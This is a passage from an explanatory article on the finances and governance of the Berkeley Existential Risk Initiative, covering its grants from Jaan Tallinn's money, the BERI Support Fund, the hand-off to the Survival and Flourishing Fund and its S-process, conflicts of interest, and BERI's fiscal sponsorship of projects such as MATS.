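| October 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $50,000 | – |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
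| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | – |
| January 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | Center for Applied Rationality | $100,000 | LessWrong 2.0, a new version of an online forum about reasoning and AI |
| February or March 2018 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |

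These grants total $1,375,000. BERI made the first four before Tallinn's December donation, so it must have paid for them with other money. That money may have come from an earlier gift from him, since BERI's 2017 income was about $2.7 million more than the December gift and the other grants and donations it is known to have received that year.

The two grants to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, show how an intermediary can help. A donor with millions to give would probably not want to spend much time on a $5,000 grant for a symposium, but BERI could handle it as part of its routine work.

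The $800,000 grant was a much bigger bet, nearly twice what Open Philanthropy had given BERI for eighteen months. The Center for Applied Rationality could use a building for years and sell it if the plan failed, so the money would not necessarily be lost. But the connection to existential risk was indirect. A venue reduces that risk only if the workshops held there help people do useful work they would not otherwise have done, which is very hard to measure.

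BERI's accounts give an idea of the scale of what followed. The figures from Siviq are in millions of dollars.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8.28 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
| Spending | 0.67 | 3.84 | 3.51 |
| Net assets at year end | 7.61 | 5.44 | 2.86 |

BERI's net assets therefore fell by about $4.8 million in two years. The totals cover both grants and BERI's other work, including the engineers it hired for CHAI, so they don't show how much went to other charities. The three grants to organizations listed for early 2018 and the awards to individuals that year total about $1.7 million, or 44 percent of BERI's 2018 spending.

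### The BERI Support Fund

In January 2018, a month after Tallinn's $5 million donation, BERI's leaders incorporated a second charity called the BERI Support Fund. Timelines Wiki reports that the fund increased oversight of grantmaking, but follows the claim with a skeptical "how?" in brackets.

The fund was a "Type I supporting organization". Such a charity counts as a public charity because it supports another public charity that controls it, much as a company controls a subsidiary, so it does not need many donors of its own. According to the fund's 2018 tax return on Siviq, BERI could appoint a majority of the fund's directors. The fund's stated purpose also barred it from supporting organizations that its donors, or people related to them, controlled directly or indirectly, so it could not use any donation from Tallinn to support a charity he controlled.

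As safeguards, the fund had a separate board, kept minutes and required its directors and officers to disclose possible conflicts of interest every year. But the board had only three members, and its president was Critch, BERI's executive director, who also kept the fund's books. BERI paid the treasurer, McKenzie Ashkie, $13,079 that year. The third member, Raymond Arnold, reported no hours of work for BERI. The return counts all three as independent, but with Critch as president, the board could not provide much outside oversight of BERI.

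The board had little to oversee at first. In 2018 the fund began investigating some possible grants but completed none. It spent $3,984, all on office expenses, and BERI did most of its administrative work.

By then the fund held about $1.5 million. It had received a gift of property worth $1,532,801 and sold it for $1,513,378. The public copy of the return omits the donor's name and does not describe the property. The fund listed Europe as a place where it raised money, which is weak evidence that Tallinn was the donor.

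The return also reports a gift from a related organization, almost certainly BERI. The gift could be the property, which BERI might have received from a donor and passed on, or the other $300 that the fund received that year. If it was the property, about $1.5 million of BERI's 2018 spending went to its own supporting organization, leaving much less than the total for outside recipients.

### Did the public support test matter?

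Tax rules may also explain the fund. Only a small part of a very large gift from one person counts toward the public support test. The December donation was about 60 percent of BERI's 2017 income, so it could have made the test harder to pass.

BERI's income from 2017 to 2021 was about $15.6 million. If Tallinn gave the $5 million in his own name, at most about $311,000 of it, or 2 percent of BERI's income, would have counted as public support. BERI needed public support of about $5.2 million, a third of its income, so a little under half of the other $10.6 million would have had to count. That was achievable, but another direct gift of the same size would have made it much harder.

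A supporting organization doesn't have to pass this test, so a large gift to the Support Fund would not have counted against BERI. The timing fits this explanation, and the fund's weak oversight makes it more plausible that tax was at least part of the reason. However, a new charity can't lose its status by failing the test in its first five years, so BERI was not in immediate danger. If Tallinn made his December gift through a donor-advised fund, the whole sum would generally have counted as public support and would not have hurt BERI on the test. No one involved seems to have given tax as the reason.

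The fund had little to do by 2021, when, according to Siviq, Critch reported working three minutes a week for it. Cause IQ now lists the fund as terminated.

### Grants for computing and for individuals

BERI also tried two smaller kinds of grant. One was an experimental program of computing grants, announced on December 1, 2017. Timelines Wiki lists no awards from the program, so it may have stayed small. BERI later helped researchers with computing on a much larger scale through CHAI's cluster.

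In 2018 BERI invited individuals from any country to compete for "Project Grants", with a total budget of $750,000 and an application deadline of June 30. Tallinn sponsored BERI's grants to both individuals and organizations. BERI later mentioned seeking his money for a competition in fall 2018. This was probably the same competition, because BERI had planned to start notifying winners by the end of August.

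The grants were for people who needed less supervision than a BERI contractor. A full-time project could receive up to $300,000 a year, including at most $150,000 in salary. BERI reduced both limits in proportion for part-time work. For example, a programmer who kept her job and spent one day a week on the project could receive up to $60,000 a year, including at most $30,000 in salary.

She would also need her employer's written agreement to reduce her hours, and her combined commitments could not exceed 50 hours a week. If she worked for a university or public charity, but not a company, BERI would let her employer keep all the intellectual property, which made these negotiations easier. She could also leave part of the grant with BERI to pay for expenses, so that it would not count as her income.

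BERI promised a selection committee of at least three people, each with at least a year's experience in research, management or leadership at an institution concerned with humanity's long-term survival. At least 21 percent of the members had to come from outside BERI. A committee of three or four therefore needed only one outsider, whom BERI's own people could outvote. The members were anonymous, which protected them from lobbying and angry applicants but prevented anyone outside BERI from checking whether a member was a friend or colleague of a winner.

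Grantable's *Project Grants Program* summarizes the results:

| | 2018 round |
|---|---|
| Applications | 55 |
| Grants | 18 |
| Total awarded | $799,465 |
| Smallest and largest grant | $1,900 and $150,000 |
| Committee members | 3 |
| Time spent on review | About 77 hours |

The average grant was about $44,000. BERI exceeded its budget by almost $50,000, which its rules allowed if the applications were good enough. The subjects ranged from AI safety and policy to websites for forecasting existential risks. They also included "circling", a group conversation practice that some people in the Bay Area's existential-risk community used to improve their relationships.

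The committee considered each applicant's past work and references, the project's likely impact and cost-effectiveness, possible harms, and what would happen without BERI's money. It spent about 1.4 hours on each application, or 28 minutes per member if the three shared the work equally. This seems enough to reject a weak proposal or approve $1,900 for a conference, but little for a $150,000 project by someone the committee had never met. Members could spend more time on difficult cases. They also consulted references and advisors, though BERI acknowledged that its instructions to referees had been unclear.

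BERI expected several projects to fail and was willing to accept a report on what the grantee had learned. But it reserved the right to ask for the money back if it thought the grantee had not made a strong effort and had learned little. One reader on the EA Forum worried that this would undo much of the grants' value, because people take on risky projects more readily when their income is secure. BERI replied that it would very rarely ask for repayment. It offered nervous grantees monthly or quarterly check-ins, and also offered to agree in advance on what would count as a strong effort.

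### Asking the public about three organizations

BERI gathered some references publicly. Apparently in 2018, Critch posted a request on the EA Forum on BERI's behalf for feedback about the Institute for Philosophical Research, Leverage Research and Paradigm Academy, which were presumably possible grantees. He asked people with direct experience of any of them to fill in a testimonial form and pass it on to others, explaining that the answers would help BERI form an opinion of the three organizations.

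A public request for feedback can reach former employees and dissatisfied participants whom an organization would never name as references. It was a useful precaution for a grantmaker that otherwise depended heavily on people its director knew. But readers may conclude that something is wrong with an organization just because a funder is asking about it. Critch's wording was neutral, but it would have been fairer to ask for public feedback on every large grant or on none. Timelines Wiki lists no BERI grant to any of the three by April 2018. That doesn't show that the feedback was bad, since BERI may have decided against a grant for other reasons or never received an application.

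### Critch's overlapping roles

Critch ran BERI, chaired its board, advised Tallinn and worked at CHAI, which BERI was helping. He reported working 7.7 hours a week at BERI in 2018 and 8 hours a week in 2019, close to the one day a week he had planned. BERI did not pay him, so he had no salary to protect, but he could still influence which organizations and ideas got money.

None of the grants recorded by April 2018 went to CHAI, so Critch's job there mattered less for the grants program than for BERI's services to the center. But 87 percent of the $1,375,000 in the table above went to two organizations he had past ties to. The Center for Applied Rationality, which he had co-founded, received $1 million, and MIRI, where he had been a research fellow, received $200,000. Another 11 percent went to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded.

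This does not show that Critch or Tallinn acted improperly. Few organizations worked on existential risk in 2017, and people who cared about the subject had often helped start them. Critch also knew more about the Center for Applied Rationality than an outsider could have learned in a few interviews. A past role is usually a weaker conflict than a current job or a financial stake. But people tend to think well of organizations they helped build, so someone without such ties should have reviewed the $800,000 grant closely. It would also have helped if BERI had published who took part in each decision and who recused themselves.

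In April 2018, BERI announced the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative to support local people concerned with existential risk, but did not describe any planned activities. Its manager, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, joined BERI as a volunteer. By then, BERI had awarded her organization three grants in about four months.

BERI had thought about trust before Tallinn's large donation. On October 19, 2017, Critch published a post on BERI's blog about ethics, oversight and growth. It drew on two earlier posts from his own blog about "deserving trust", by which he meant being trustworthy and not just having a good reputation.

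The first of those posts used Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a very accurate predictor offers someone two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million only if the predictor expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind. In one version, the boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 even after seeing that they could take both. Tallinn was in a similar position to the predictor, because he had to hand over his money before he could see how BERI would use it.

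In the second post, in May 2017, Critch wrote that he wanted to be "deserving of the implicit trust of the societies and institutions" that had given him influence. This is a good standard for a grantmaker, and it may have made Critch more careful, but it concerns character, and neither Tallinn nor a rejected applicant could check whether he met it. BERI's independent board members and conflict-of-interest policy were more useful safeguards, provided the board was willing to overrule its chair.

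Critch continued to hold overlapping roles after BERI handed Tallinn's grantmaking to others. Longterm Wiki has a later copy of what appears to be his own web page, which lists about a day a week at CHAI, two hours a week as an unpaid advisor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and an hour a month as BERI's president.

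## Moving the grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In August 2019, BERI announced that it would give up its part in Tallinn's grants to charities. The work would pass to "one or more other teams and/or processes" outside BERI, and Critch would oversee the change. BERI expected Tallinn to keep funding work on existential risk through other grantmakers, probably with Critch as an independent advisor. Griffes (2019) shared the news on the EA Forum on August 27 in *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*. On September 9 he added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund was running some of the grants.

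BERI kept making grants to individuals as part of its collaborations. It had not decided whether to ask Tallinn to pay for another open competition like the one in 2018.

BERI did not explain the change when it announced it, but several reasons are plausible. Critch was spending about eight hours a week on BERI, which was little time to run a charity and help grant millions of dollars. BERI also had a conflict of interest, since it was choosing other charities to receive Tallinn's money while it needed donors for its own work. And without the grants program, its staff could concentrate on university groups.

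### A fund without much money of its own

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it helps donors choose charities but need not hold their money. In late 2019, for example, it listed a $20,000 grant from Tallinn to CSER. Tallinn could send that sum directly to Cambridge in America, the receiving charity.

The fund did have some money at first. In 2019 BERI's program of grants to organizations gave it about $2 million, which had originally come from Tallinn. This grant would account for most of the $2.6 million drop in BERI's net assets that year. The money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so nobody had to set up another charity.

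The new account was legally separate from BERI, but its advisors were the members of BERI's board. BERI had promised to hand the work to a team or process separate from itself, yet the people who had been responsible for Tallinn's money at BERI were still advising on about $2 million of it.

The account could pay charities but not individuals, because American law puts a 20 percent tax on grants from donor-advised funds to individuals. It could still support a person's work through a grant to a university, which counts as a charity. In 2020 the fund recommended that Tallinn give $30,000 to Johns Hopkins University so that one person could take a master's degree in mental health.

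The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) directed people to a sister body, "SAF", for individual grants if they had no charity to receive the money. SAF seems to be an earlier name for Survival and Flourishing Projects, the fiscally sponsored project that Critch runs. According to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*, the two bodies share a mission and leaders but have no formal relationship. Together they could do both kinds of grantmaking that BERI had done for Tallinn.

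### Who paid for the grants

The fund's first round, in the third quarter of 2019, gave $880,000 to six mostly well-known organizations. By September 9 the fund was inviting written applications for a second round, with a deadline of October 4. The table shows the recommended grants in thousands of dollars.

| Round | Fund's own account | Jaan Tallinn | Jed McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | 880 | – | – |
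| 2019, fourth quarter | 920 | 1,090 | – |
| 2020, first half | 650 | 920 | 250 |
| 2020, second half | 432 | 2,705 | 250 |
| 2021, first half | – | 9,513 | 243 |
| 2021, second half | – | 8,859 | 250 |

The figures leave out $500,000 from a family foundation in late 2021 and $218,000 for FHI's Research Scholars Programme in late 2020. The fund first listed the FHI grant as its own but now attributes it to SAF.

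Most of these numbers come from the list of grants on the fund's home page, which omits Tallinn's grants from the fourth quarter of 2019 and so makes it look as if the account paid for everything that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) names Tallinn as a separate funder and lists fifteen grants from him, which total more than the account's grants.

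The account was therefore the only funder of the first round, then became less important as Tallinn gave more in his own name. No grant in either 2021 round came from it. In *jaan tallinn's 2020 philanthropy overview*, Tallinn reported making $4.3 million of "endpoint grants" in 2020, about twice the minimum he had pledged, mostly through the fund's rounds. His grants in that year's two rounds come to $3.6 million, or about 84 percent of his total if he paid them all in 2020.

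The account's listed grants add up to $2.88 million, nearly $900,000 more than BERI's original payment. Interest could not have covered the difference, because the money was granted out almost as soon as it arrived. BERI may have made a second payment. Impala, a website that summarizes charities' tax filings, lists a total of $2.5 million in grants from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. BERI also spent about $850,000 more than it received in 2020, which would be consistent with a second payment that year.

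Even $2.5 million would leave a gap of about $380,000. Tallinn could have filled it, or the money could have come from the BERI Support Fund, which held about $1.5 million at the end of 2018. Some of the recommended grants may also not have been made, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that it might drop any that proved too difficult to arrange. It names only BERI as a source of the account's money, so these explanations are guesses.

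The rounds have since grown much larger. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected donors to distribute $63.64 million through its main round, more than thirty times what BERI had given to start the fund. Volunteers ran the fund in 2020, but a company called Survival and Flourishing Corp now employs people to develop the fund's software and run the grantmaking process.

### How the S-process divides the money

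BERI's committees had approved or rejected grants. The fund instead began using the S-process ("S" for "simulation"), which Critch helped to develop. Several assessors, called recommenders, estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. The estimate normally falls as the grant grows, because an organization tends to spend its first dollars on its most useful work. Each funder then specifies how much it values relying on each recommender. A spreadsheet uses these numbers to simulate what would happen if the funders let each recommender direct part of the money. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their estimates, and the funders can adjust the final amounts.

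Suppose Ana and Ben are recommending how to divide $80,000 among three charities. They rate the value of the first dollar to each charity from 0 to 10. Any rating above zero falls by one point for every $10,000 the charity receives.

| Charity | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Average | Grant if each directs $40,000 | Grant if Ana directs $60,000 and Ben $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 0 | 5 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
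| South | 0 | 10 | 5 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| West | 6 | 6 | 6 | $0 | $10,000 |

With equal budgets, Ana spends everything on North, because she doesn't come to value it less than West before her money runs out. Ben does the same with South. West gets nothing, even though it has the highest average rating. If the funder trusts Ana more and gives her $60,000, she puts the first $40,000 into North. She then values North and West equally, so she splits the remaining $20,000 between them.

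The fund designed the process this way to support projects that at least one recommender was excited about, which helps unusual ideas that a committee might reject. The danger is that one recommender's mistake can get a bad project funded unless the others talk that person out of it.

Any recommender could also veto the group's official endorsement of a grant, which kept it off the published list for that round, but a funder could still make the grant. Recommenders and funders could talk privately as much as they liked. The published list therefore records what the group endorsed, and Tallinn may have made other grants because of what he learned in the process.

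### A wider range of recipients

The second round of 2019 supported 20 organizations and projects. The public record of BERI's grants to organizations, which ends in April 2018, has only four recipients. Inviting written applications probably helped reach more recipients, because an organization no longer had to wait for someone at BERI to think of it.

The causes also became more varied. The largest total in that round was $300,000 for the Longevity Research Institute, which works to extend human life. The account also gave $100,000 to a meditation project called Optimizing Awakening and Kindness, and $30,000 to the Earth Law Center. These are further from existential risk than most of what BERI had funded. When a reader asked about the longevity grants, Tallinn replied that he considered life extension less important than extending the life of civilization, but was happy to fund both because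 they didn't compete much for talented people.

The money also became less concentrated on organizations with ties to Critch. The Center for Applied Rationality and MIRI had received 87 percent of BERI's recorded grants. In 2019 and 2020, they received about 39 percent of the money from the fund's account, including grants for projects they hosted, such as LessWrong.

### BERI applies for money

BERI first appears on the fund's list in early 2020, with $20,000 from Tallinn for its collaboration with CSER. Later that year it received $247,000, described as general support but probably meant for engineers at CHAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) shows that this money also came from Tallinn, not from the account BERI had financed. It was his fourth-largest grant of the round, after those to CHAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.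 BERI was now competing for Tallinn's money, which it had been distributing little more than a year earlier.

In that round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked applicants for an organization chart, anonymized salaries, a one-page budget and an estimate of the money they already had available. It also asked which other funders had turned them down, and invited them to mention any past supporters who had reduced or ended their support. These were sensible questions, because applicants have good reason to leave such things out of a proposal. The fund also asked for a one-to-three-sentence plan for improving humanity's prospects, which was probably easy for BERI because its mission was almost the same as the fund's.

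The form also required applicants to accept that the grant might be very different from what they had requested, which made it harder for BERI to plan its hiring. Applications closed on September 5, and the fund planned to pay grants in December. So BERI had to wait about three months for an answer, much longer than it normally wanted its own collaborators to wait for help.

### What happened to the conflict of interest

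The hand-off solved part of the problem, because BERI no longer chose the recipients of Tallinn's donations and had to make its own case to recommenders who could compare it with other applicants. Bernath also took over the daily running of BERI in 2020, so the person who had advised Tallinn on his grants was no longer the one spending the money.

Critch, who chaired BERI's board, also set up the fund with Tallinn's support and was one of the six recommenders in the fourth quarter of 2019. The fund's account was also a funder in that round, so its advisors had to specify how much to rely on each recommender. BERI's board members advised the account, so Critch may have helped decide how much weight to give his own opinions. BERI received nothing in that round, but the Center for Applied Rationality received $200,000 and CSER, one of BERI's collaborators, received $70,000.

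He also stayed at BERI. Grantable's record of BERI's 2023 tax filing lists him as board chair and president, working one hour a week. He was unpaid, but he would naturally want BERI's applications to succeed.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Critch helped assess BERI's application in late 2020. Only two of the six recommenders in that round, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, agreed to be named. As with BERI's anonymous committee in 2018, rejected applicants could not check whether someone with a stake in a competitor had judged their work.

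The recommenders moved in similar circles, though not all of them came from BERI. Habryka and Alex Zhu both took part in the 2019 round and also helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund, the source of BERI's first grant. They joined the fund after that grant, so they had no earlier decision to defend. Still, an organization that failed to impress one of these funders would have met some of the same people at the other.

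By late 2021 the process had explicit rules for conflicts of interest. Recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and voted on how to treat them. Someone with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but had to stay out of other discussions of it and could not direct money to it. This safeguard is reasonable but weaker than it would be on an ordinary committee, because a grant needs only one enthusiastic recommender. An organization can lose a friend's support and still do well if another recommender likes it. The fund did not describe such rules in its announcements for the fourth quarter of 2019 or the second half of 2020.

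Tallinn was fairly well protected because he knew about Critch's roles, chose how much to rely on each recommender and could change the final amounts. The conflict of interest mattered more to other applicants, who were competing with BERI for money under a process that BERI's chair had helped design.

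## From helping university groups to hosting whole projects

In 2020, when BERI first competed for Tallinn's money, it applied on behalf of university groups that could receive donations without it. By 2026 BERI was also a fiscal sponsor, meaning it held the money and employed the staff of projects with no charitable status of their own.

### Counting BERI's growth

BERI has given several figures for the number of groups it supports, but they don't all measure the same thing.

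| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations in its survey |
| Later in 2022 | 22 | Groups it was supporting |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups it was working with |
| April 2026 | Over 115 | "Active collaborations" in 15 countries |
| 2026 | Over 150 | Groups and projects supported, presumably since 2017 |

The first three figures are roughly comparable and suggest that BERI's university work grew about two and a half times in two years. The later figures probably include hosted projects, and the last one seems to include groups that BERI no longer helps, so they don't show that BERI quadrupled in size after January 2024.

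BERI described the 115 collaborations as active when it advertised two jobs on the EA Forum, but that figure may have been the total number of groups it had supported by then. Its 2026 home page gives a headline figure of 150 and, further down, says BERI has supported "over 115" groups in one place and "over 105" in another. These lower numbers look like leftovers from earlier versions of the page.

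The home page also gives a count of more than 550 people, including researchers, contractors and grant recipients. BERI had only 30 employees during 2023.

BERI puts its program spending since 2017 at more than $33 million. This is plausible, since its tax filings show total spending of about $31.2 million by the end of 2024, including management. Much of the money went to things other than university groups, including Tallinn's grants to other charities, the roughly $2 million that started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a large training program. By August 2023, BERI had spent roughly $20 million in all, and it valued its support for university groups at over $6 million.

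For 2025, BERI reported "$8.26M in grants" without saying whether it had received or awarded them. It probably received them, because it awarded only $2.5 million in grants in 2024, when its total income was $5.8 million. An annual report for 2025 would settle the question, but the latest one on BERI's transparency page is for 2023.

Elizabeth Cooper now leads BERI. She was still Sawyer Bernath's deputy in October 2024 and had become executive director by April 2026. For a year from March 2024 she was also a visiting researcher at CSER, where she was to help with fundraising and field-building, according to CSER's *Elizabeth Cooper*. BERI explicitly wants her own deputy to be a potential successor who could run the organization alone within one to two years, so it may change leaders again fairly soon.

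### What a fiscal sponsor takes on

When BERI pays an engineer at CHAI, the University of California is still responsible for CHAI, but a fully sponsored project has no separate institution responsible for it. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that such a project, known as "Model A", is legally an internal part of the sponsor. Its money, debts, employees and contractors are all the sponsor's.

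If a university project signs a two-year office lease and its only donor withdraws after six months, the university owes the rest of the rent. BERI would owe it for a Model A project, and would also have to answer any unfair dismissal claim by the project's staff.

The host gets more control in return. According to *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide on the EA Forum, the host has ultimate control over a project's assets. The host also normally sponsors any work visas. Control also matters when someone complains about misconduct. BERI cannot discipline a Berkeley professor who mistreats an engineer, but it can dismiss the head of a project if that person is on its payroll.

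A host is also responsible for its projects' policy work. American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not support candidates for office. If a hosted policy group breaks these rules, the host has broken them, and it could lose the tax exemption that all its other projects depend on.

In a lighter arrangement, called "Model C", the project is a separate legal body. The sponsor accepts donations for it and passes them on as grants, while the project employs its own staff and is responsible for its own debts. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) puts typical fees at 4 to 9 percent for Model C and 10 to 15 percent for Model A. Under Model A, the "fee" is an internal transfer, because the sponsor already owns the money and moves some of it from the project's account to its own general funds.

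BERI's home page has no price for hosting, so it is hard to compare its costs with those of other sponsors.

### MATS arrives and leaves

The training program MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest project BERI has hosted. It began under SERI at Stanford and brings together people who want to work on AI safety for talks, workshops and mentored research. In late 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $345,000 for the program through BERI, still listing it as the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program."

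By then BERI employed the people who ran MATS. Grantable's record of BERI's 2023 tax filing lists two MATS co-directors as full-time employees, with Ryan Kidd earning $149,845 and Christian Smith $137,700. Both earned more than Bernath, who ran BERI, which is less surprising given that MATS accounted for more than half of BERI's spending that year.

The legal arrangements for MATS were more complicated than the textbook model, because BERI seems to have been the full legal home for part of MATS and a channel for donations to another part. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* reports that Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to BERI that month, totaling $2,641,368, for its collaboration with AI Safety Support on MATS. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended $97,000 through BERI for a separate company, MATS London Ltd.

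MATS then became its own charity, MATS Research Inc., and BERI's sponsorship ended before 2024. MATS lists what BERI paid the new charity afterward:

| Date | Payment |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2024 | $1,000 |
| February 2, 2024 | $499,000 |
| May 10, 2024 | $500,000 |
| June 3, 2024 | $500,000 |
| March 5, 2025 | $450,000 |

The first payment to MATS looks like a test of the bank details before BERI sent the rest of the first half million. The payments total $1.95 million and were probably what remained of the donations BERI had been holding for the program. They account for $1.5 million of the $2.5 million in grants that BERI awarded in 2024.

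MATS did well as an independent organization, receiving about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, nearly three times the most BERI had ever spent in a year. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave 96 percent of this. If MATS had stayed, BERI's small core staff would have been responsible for a project much larger than everything else they managed combined.

Other projects have also started under a host and later left it. The research group Epoch AI received money through the charity Rethink Priorities in 2024 and through its own nonprofit in 2026, and Timaeus, an AI safety group, left a host called Ashgro between 2024 and 2025. This is a sensible way to use a host, because a new team can start work before it has a board, a payroll or a tax exemption. But it means a good host should expect to lose its most successful projects, which makes its income unpredictable.

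### The Oxford China Policy Lab and ILINA

The Oxford China Policy Lab studies China and the risks of emerging technologies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended donations to the lab through BERI of $10,000 in late 2022, $253,000 in late 2023, $219,000 in 2024, $480,000 in 2025 and $1,395,000 in 2026.

The lab's money does not go through Oxford, despite the lab's name. The university does accept such gifts, and in 2025 the fund recommended $311,000 for another group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, through Oxford's development trust. The fund also does not call the lab a "BERI collaboration", the label it has generally used for university groups such as CHAI. This suggests that BERI acts as the lab's fiscal sponsor, though the fund's table lists only the charity that receives the money, not the legal arrangement.

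The ILINA Program, which is based in Kenya and supports African researchers working on AI governance and safety, first appears in the table in 2025 with $369,000. The 2026 recommendation was for only $121,000, plus a matching pledge of up to $459,000, which the fund pays only if ILINA raises money elsewhere. ILINA could therefore receive anywhere from $121,000, about a third of its 2025 amount, to $580,000. This uncertainty makes hiring harder, because a project can't offer someone a year's contract based on a pledge that depends on other donors.

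Projects abroad also make employment harder. BERI's advertisement for a deputy mentions "employer-of-record" arrangements, in which a company in the worker's country employs her on behalf of a foreign organization. The company runs the payroll, deducts local taxes, and charges BERI for the service. This is probably easier for BERI than setting up a branch in each of 15 countries, but BERI still has to check that the work furthers its charitable purpose.

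### The 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund named BERI as the receiving charity for seven of its recommendations in the main 2026 round. The figures are in thousands of dollars.

| Recipient | Tallinn | Moskovitz | Total | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 149 | 1,246 | 1,395 | 206 |
| BERI, general support | 221 | 328 | 549 | – |
| GreenEarth | 197 | 181 | 378 | 82 |
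| Existential Risk Laboratory, Chicago | 19 | 310 | 329 | – |
| Conflict Superintelligence Institute | 186 | – | 186 | 39 |
| ILINA Program | 121 | – | 121 | 459 |
| Collaboration with CLTC, Berkeley | 57 | – | 57 | – |
| **Total** | **950** | **2,065** | **3,015** | **786** |

BERI was thus due to receive just over $3.0 million, or up to $3.8 million if its projects met the conditions for all the matching pledges.

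The total was three times the $990,000 the fund recommended through BERI in 2025. The increase came entirely from Moskovitz, who was not a funder in the 2025 round. Tallinn's share fell from $990,000 to $950,000.

University groups' share of the money that the fund recommended through BERI has also fallen, but the size of the drop depends heavily on whether the Oxford China Policy Lab counts as a university group. If it doesn't, university collaborations accounted for about $1.2 million of $1.96 million (61 percent) in 2023, and the groups at Berkeley and Chicago accounted for $386,000 of $3.0 million (13 percent) in 2026. If the lab counts in both years, the share fell from 74 percent to 59 percent. These figures cover only this fund, and BERI's university groups may have had other donors.

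The lab's size also creates a risk for BERI. The lab accounts for well over half of the earmarked money in the table, so BERI could again have one very large project that might leave. BERI was less exposed in 2026 than it had been with MATS because it also had $549,000 in general support, which it would keep if the lab left.

### Other hosts

BERI was one of many charities that received money for other people's projects in the 2026 round. Convergent Research was due to receive a larger amount, $5.75 million, for Atlas Computing and Oath Technologies. Three smaller hosts publish their terms.

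| Host | Fee | Main limits | Due for hosted projects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10 percent of revenue | AI safety projects only | $641,000 |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7 percent of spending | At least $100,000 of spending a year; AI safety, AI governance or existential risk | $108,000 |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6 percent of deposits | Budget of at least $30,000 a year | $48,000 |

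Ashgro sets its fee according to a project's size, complexity and number of employees. It is meant for teams that rely on donations and are too small to run their own charity. According to its recruitment notice, Ashgro handles their accounting, expenses, grants and personnel matters.

In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis, a research organization that also hosts outside teams, explains how it divides work with them. Convergence receives the grants, pays the staff, files the tax forms and reports regularly on the remaining cash. The team does the research, raises the money and recruits its own people. BERI offers more help with staffing, since its deputy director is expected to find and hire project personnel. That matters to a researcher who has never hired anyone, though an experienced manager may prefer to do the hiring herself.

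Players Philanthropy Fund was founded by Matt Stover, a former professional football player, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its main service as collecting and distributing charitable money. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* reports that the fund hosts about 600 projects, in fields from disaster relief to the arts. A host of that size has probably dealt with most ordinary administrative problems before, but it is less likely than BERI or Ashgro to know which donors fund AI safety, or to notice if a research project has stopped making sense.

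Players Philanthropy Fund also charges its percentage on deposits, while Convergence Analysis charges on spending. A project that receives $200,000 and spends half of it in the first year would pay Players Philanthropy Fund $12,000 that year. It would pay Convergence Analysis about $7,000 that year and the rest when it spent the remaining money. On the Oxford China Policy Lab's $1,395,000, the three hosts' ordinary rates would produce fees of roughly $70,000 to $140,000. If BERI charges nothing for the same work, its general donors are substantially subsidizing the lab.

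Rethink Priorities and the Czech organization Epistea host outside projects and also run their own programs. In 2026 Rethink Priorities was due to receive $121,000 for one outside project, the Centre for AI Security and Access. Epistea and its American affiliate were due to receive $2.04 million for four projects, about as much as BERI was due to receive for the four recipients in its table that are not clearly university groups. A host that does its own research may understand a project's work well, but it may also compete with that project for the same donors. BERI runs no research program, so it has less of this conflict, although it still competes for general support.

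### If the host fails

A university group could survive BERI's collapse. It would lose its BERI-employed staff and any earmarked money BERI still held, but the professor would keep her job and the university could still receive new gifts. A fully hosted project could lose its payroll, bank balance and ability to accept tax-deductible donations all at once.

This has happened to projects elsewhere. The International Humanities Center was hosting more than 200 projects around the world when it failed. More than $1 million in donations never reached them, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme*. The center had probably used much of the money to pay its own past bills, and an employee allegedly embezzled a six-figure sum.

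A host can also lose money without dishonesty. The Federation of Neighborhood Centers, a Philadelphia host, lost more than $400,000 of its projects' money. Its chief executive blamed bad management and denied that anyone had stolen anything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the federation had grown too quickly and neglected basic accounting. For years it used one group's money to pay another's expenses, until it could no longer put the money back. According to WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*, the founder of one project said that people had laid off staff and moved home.

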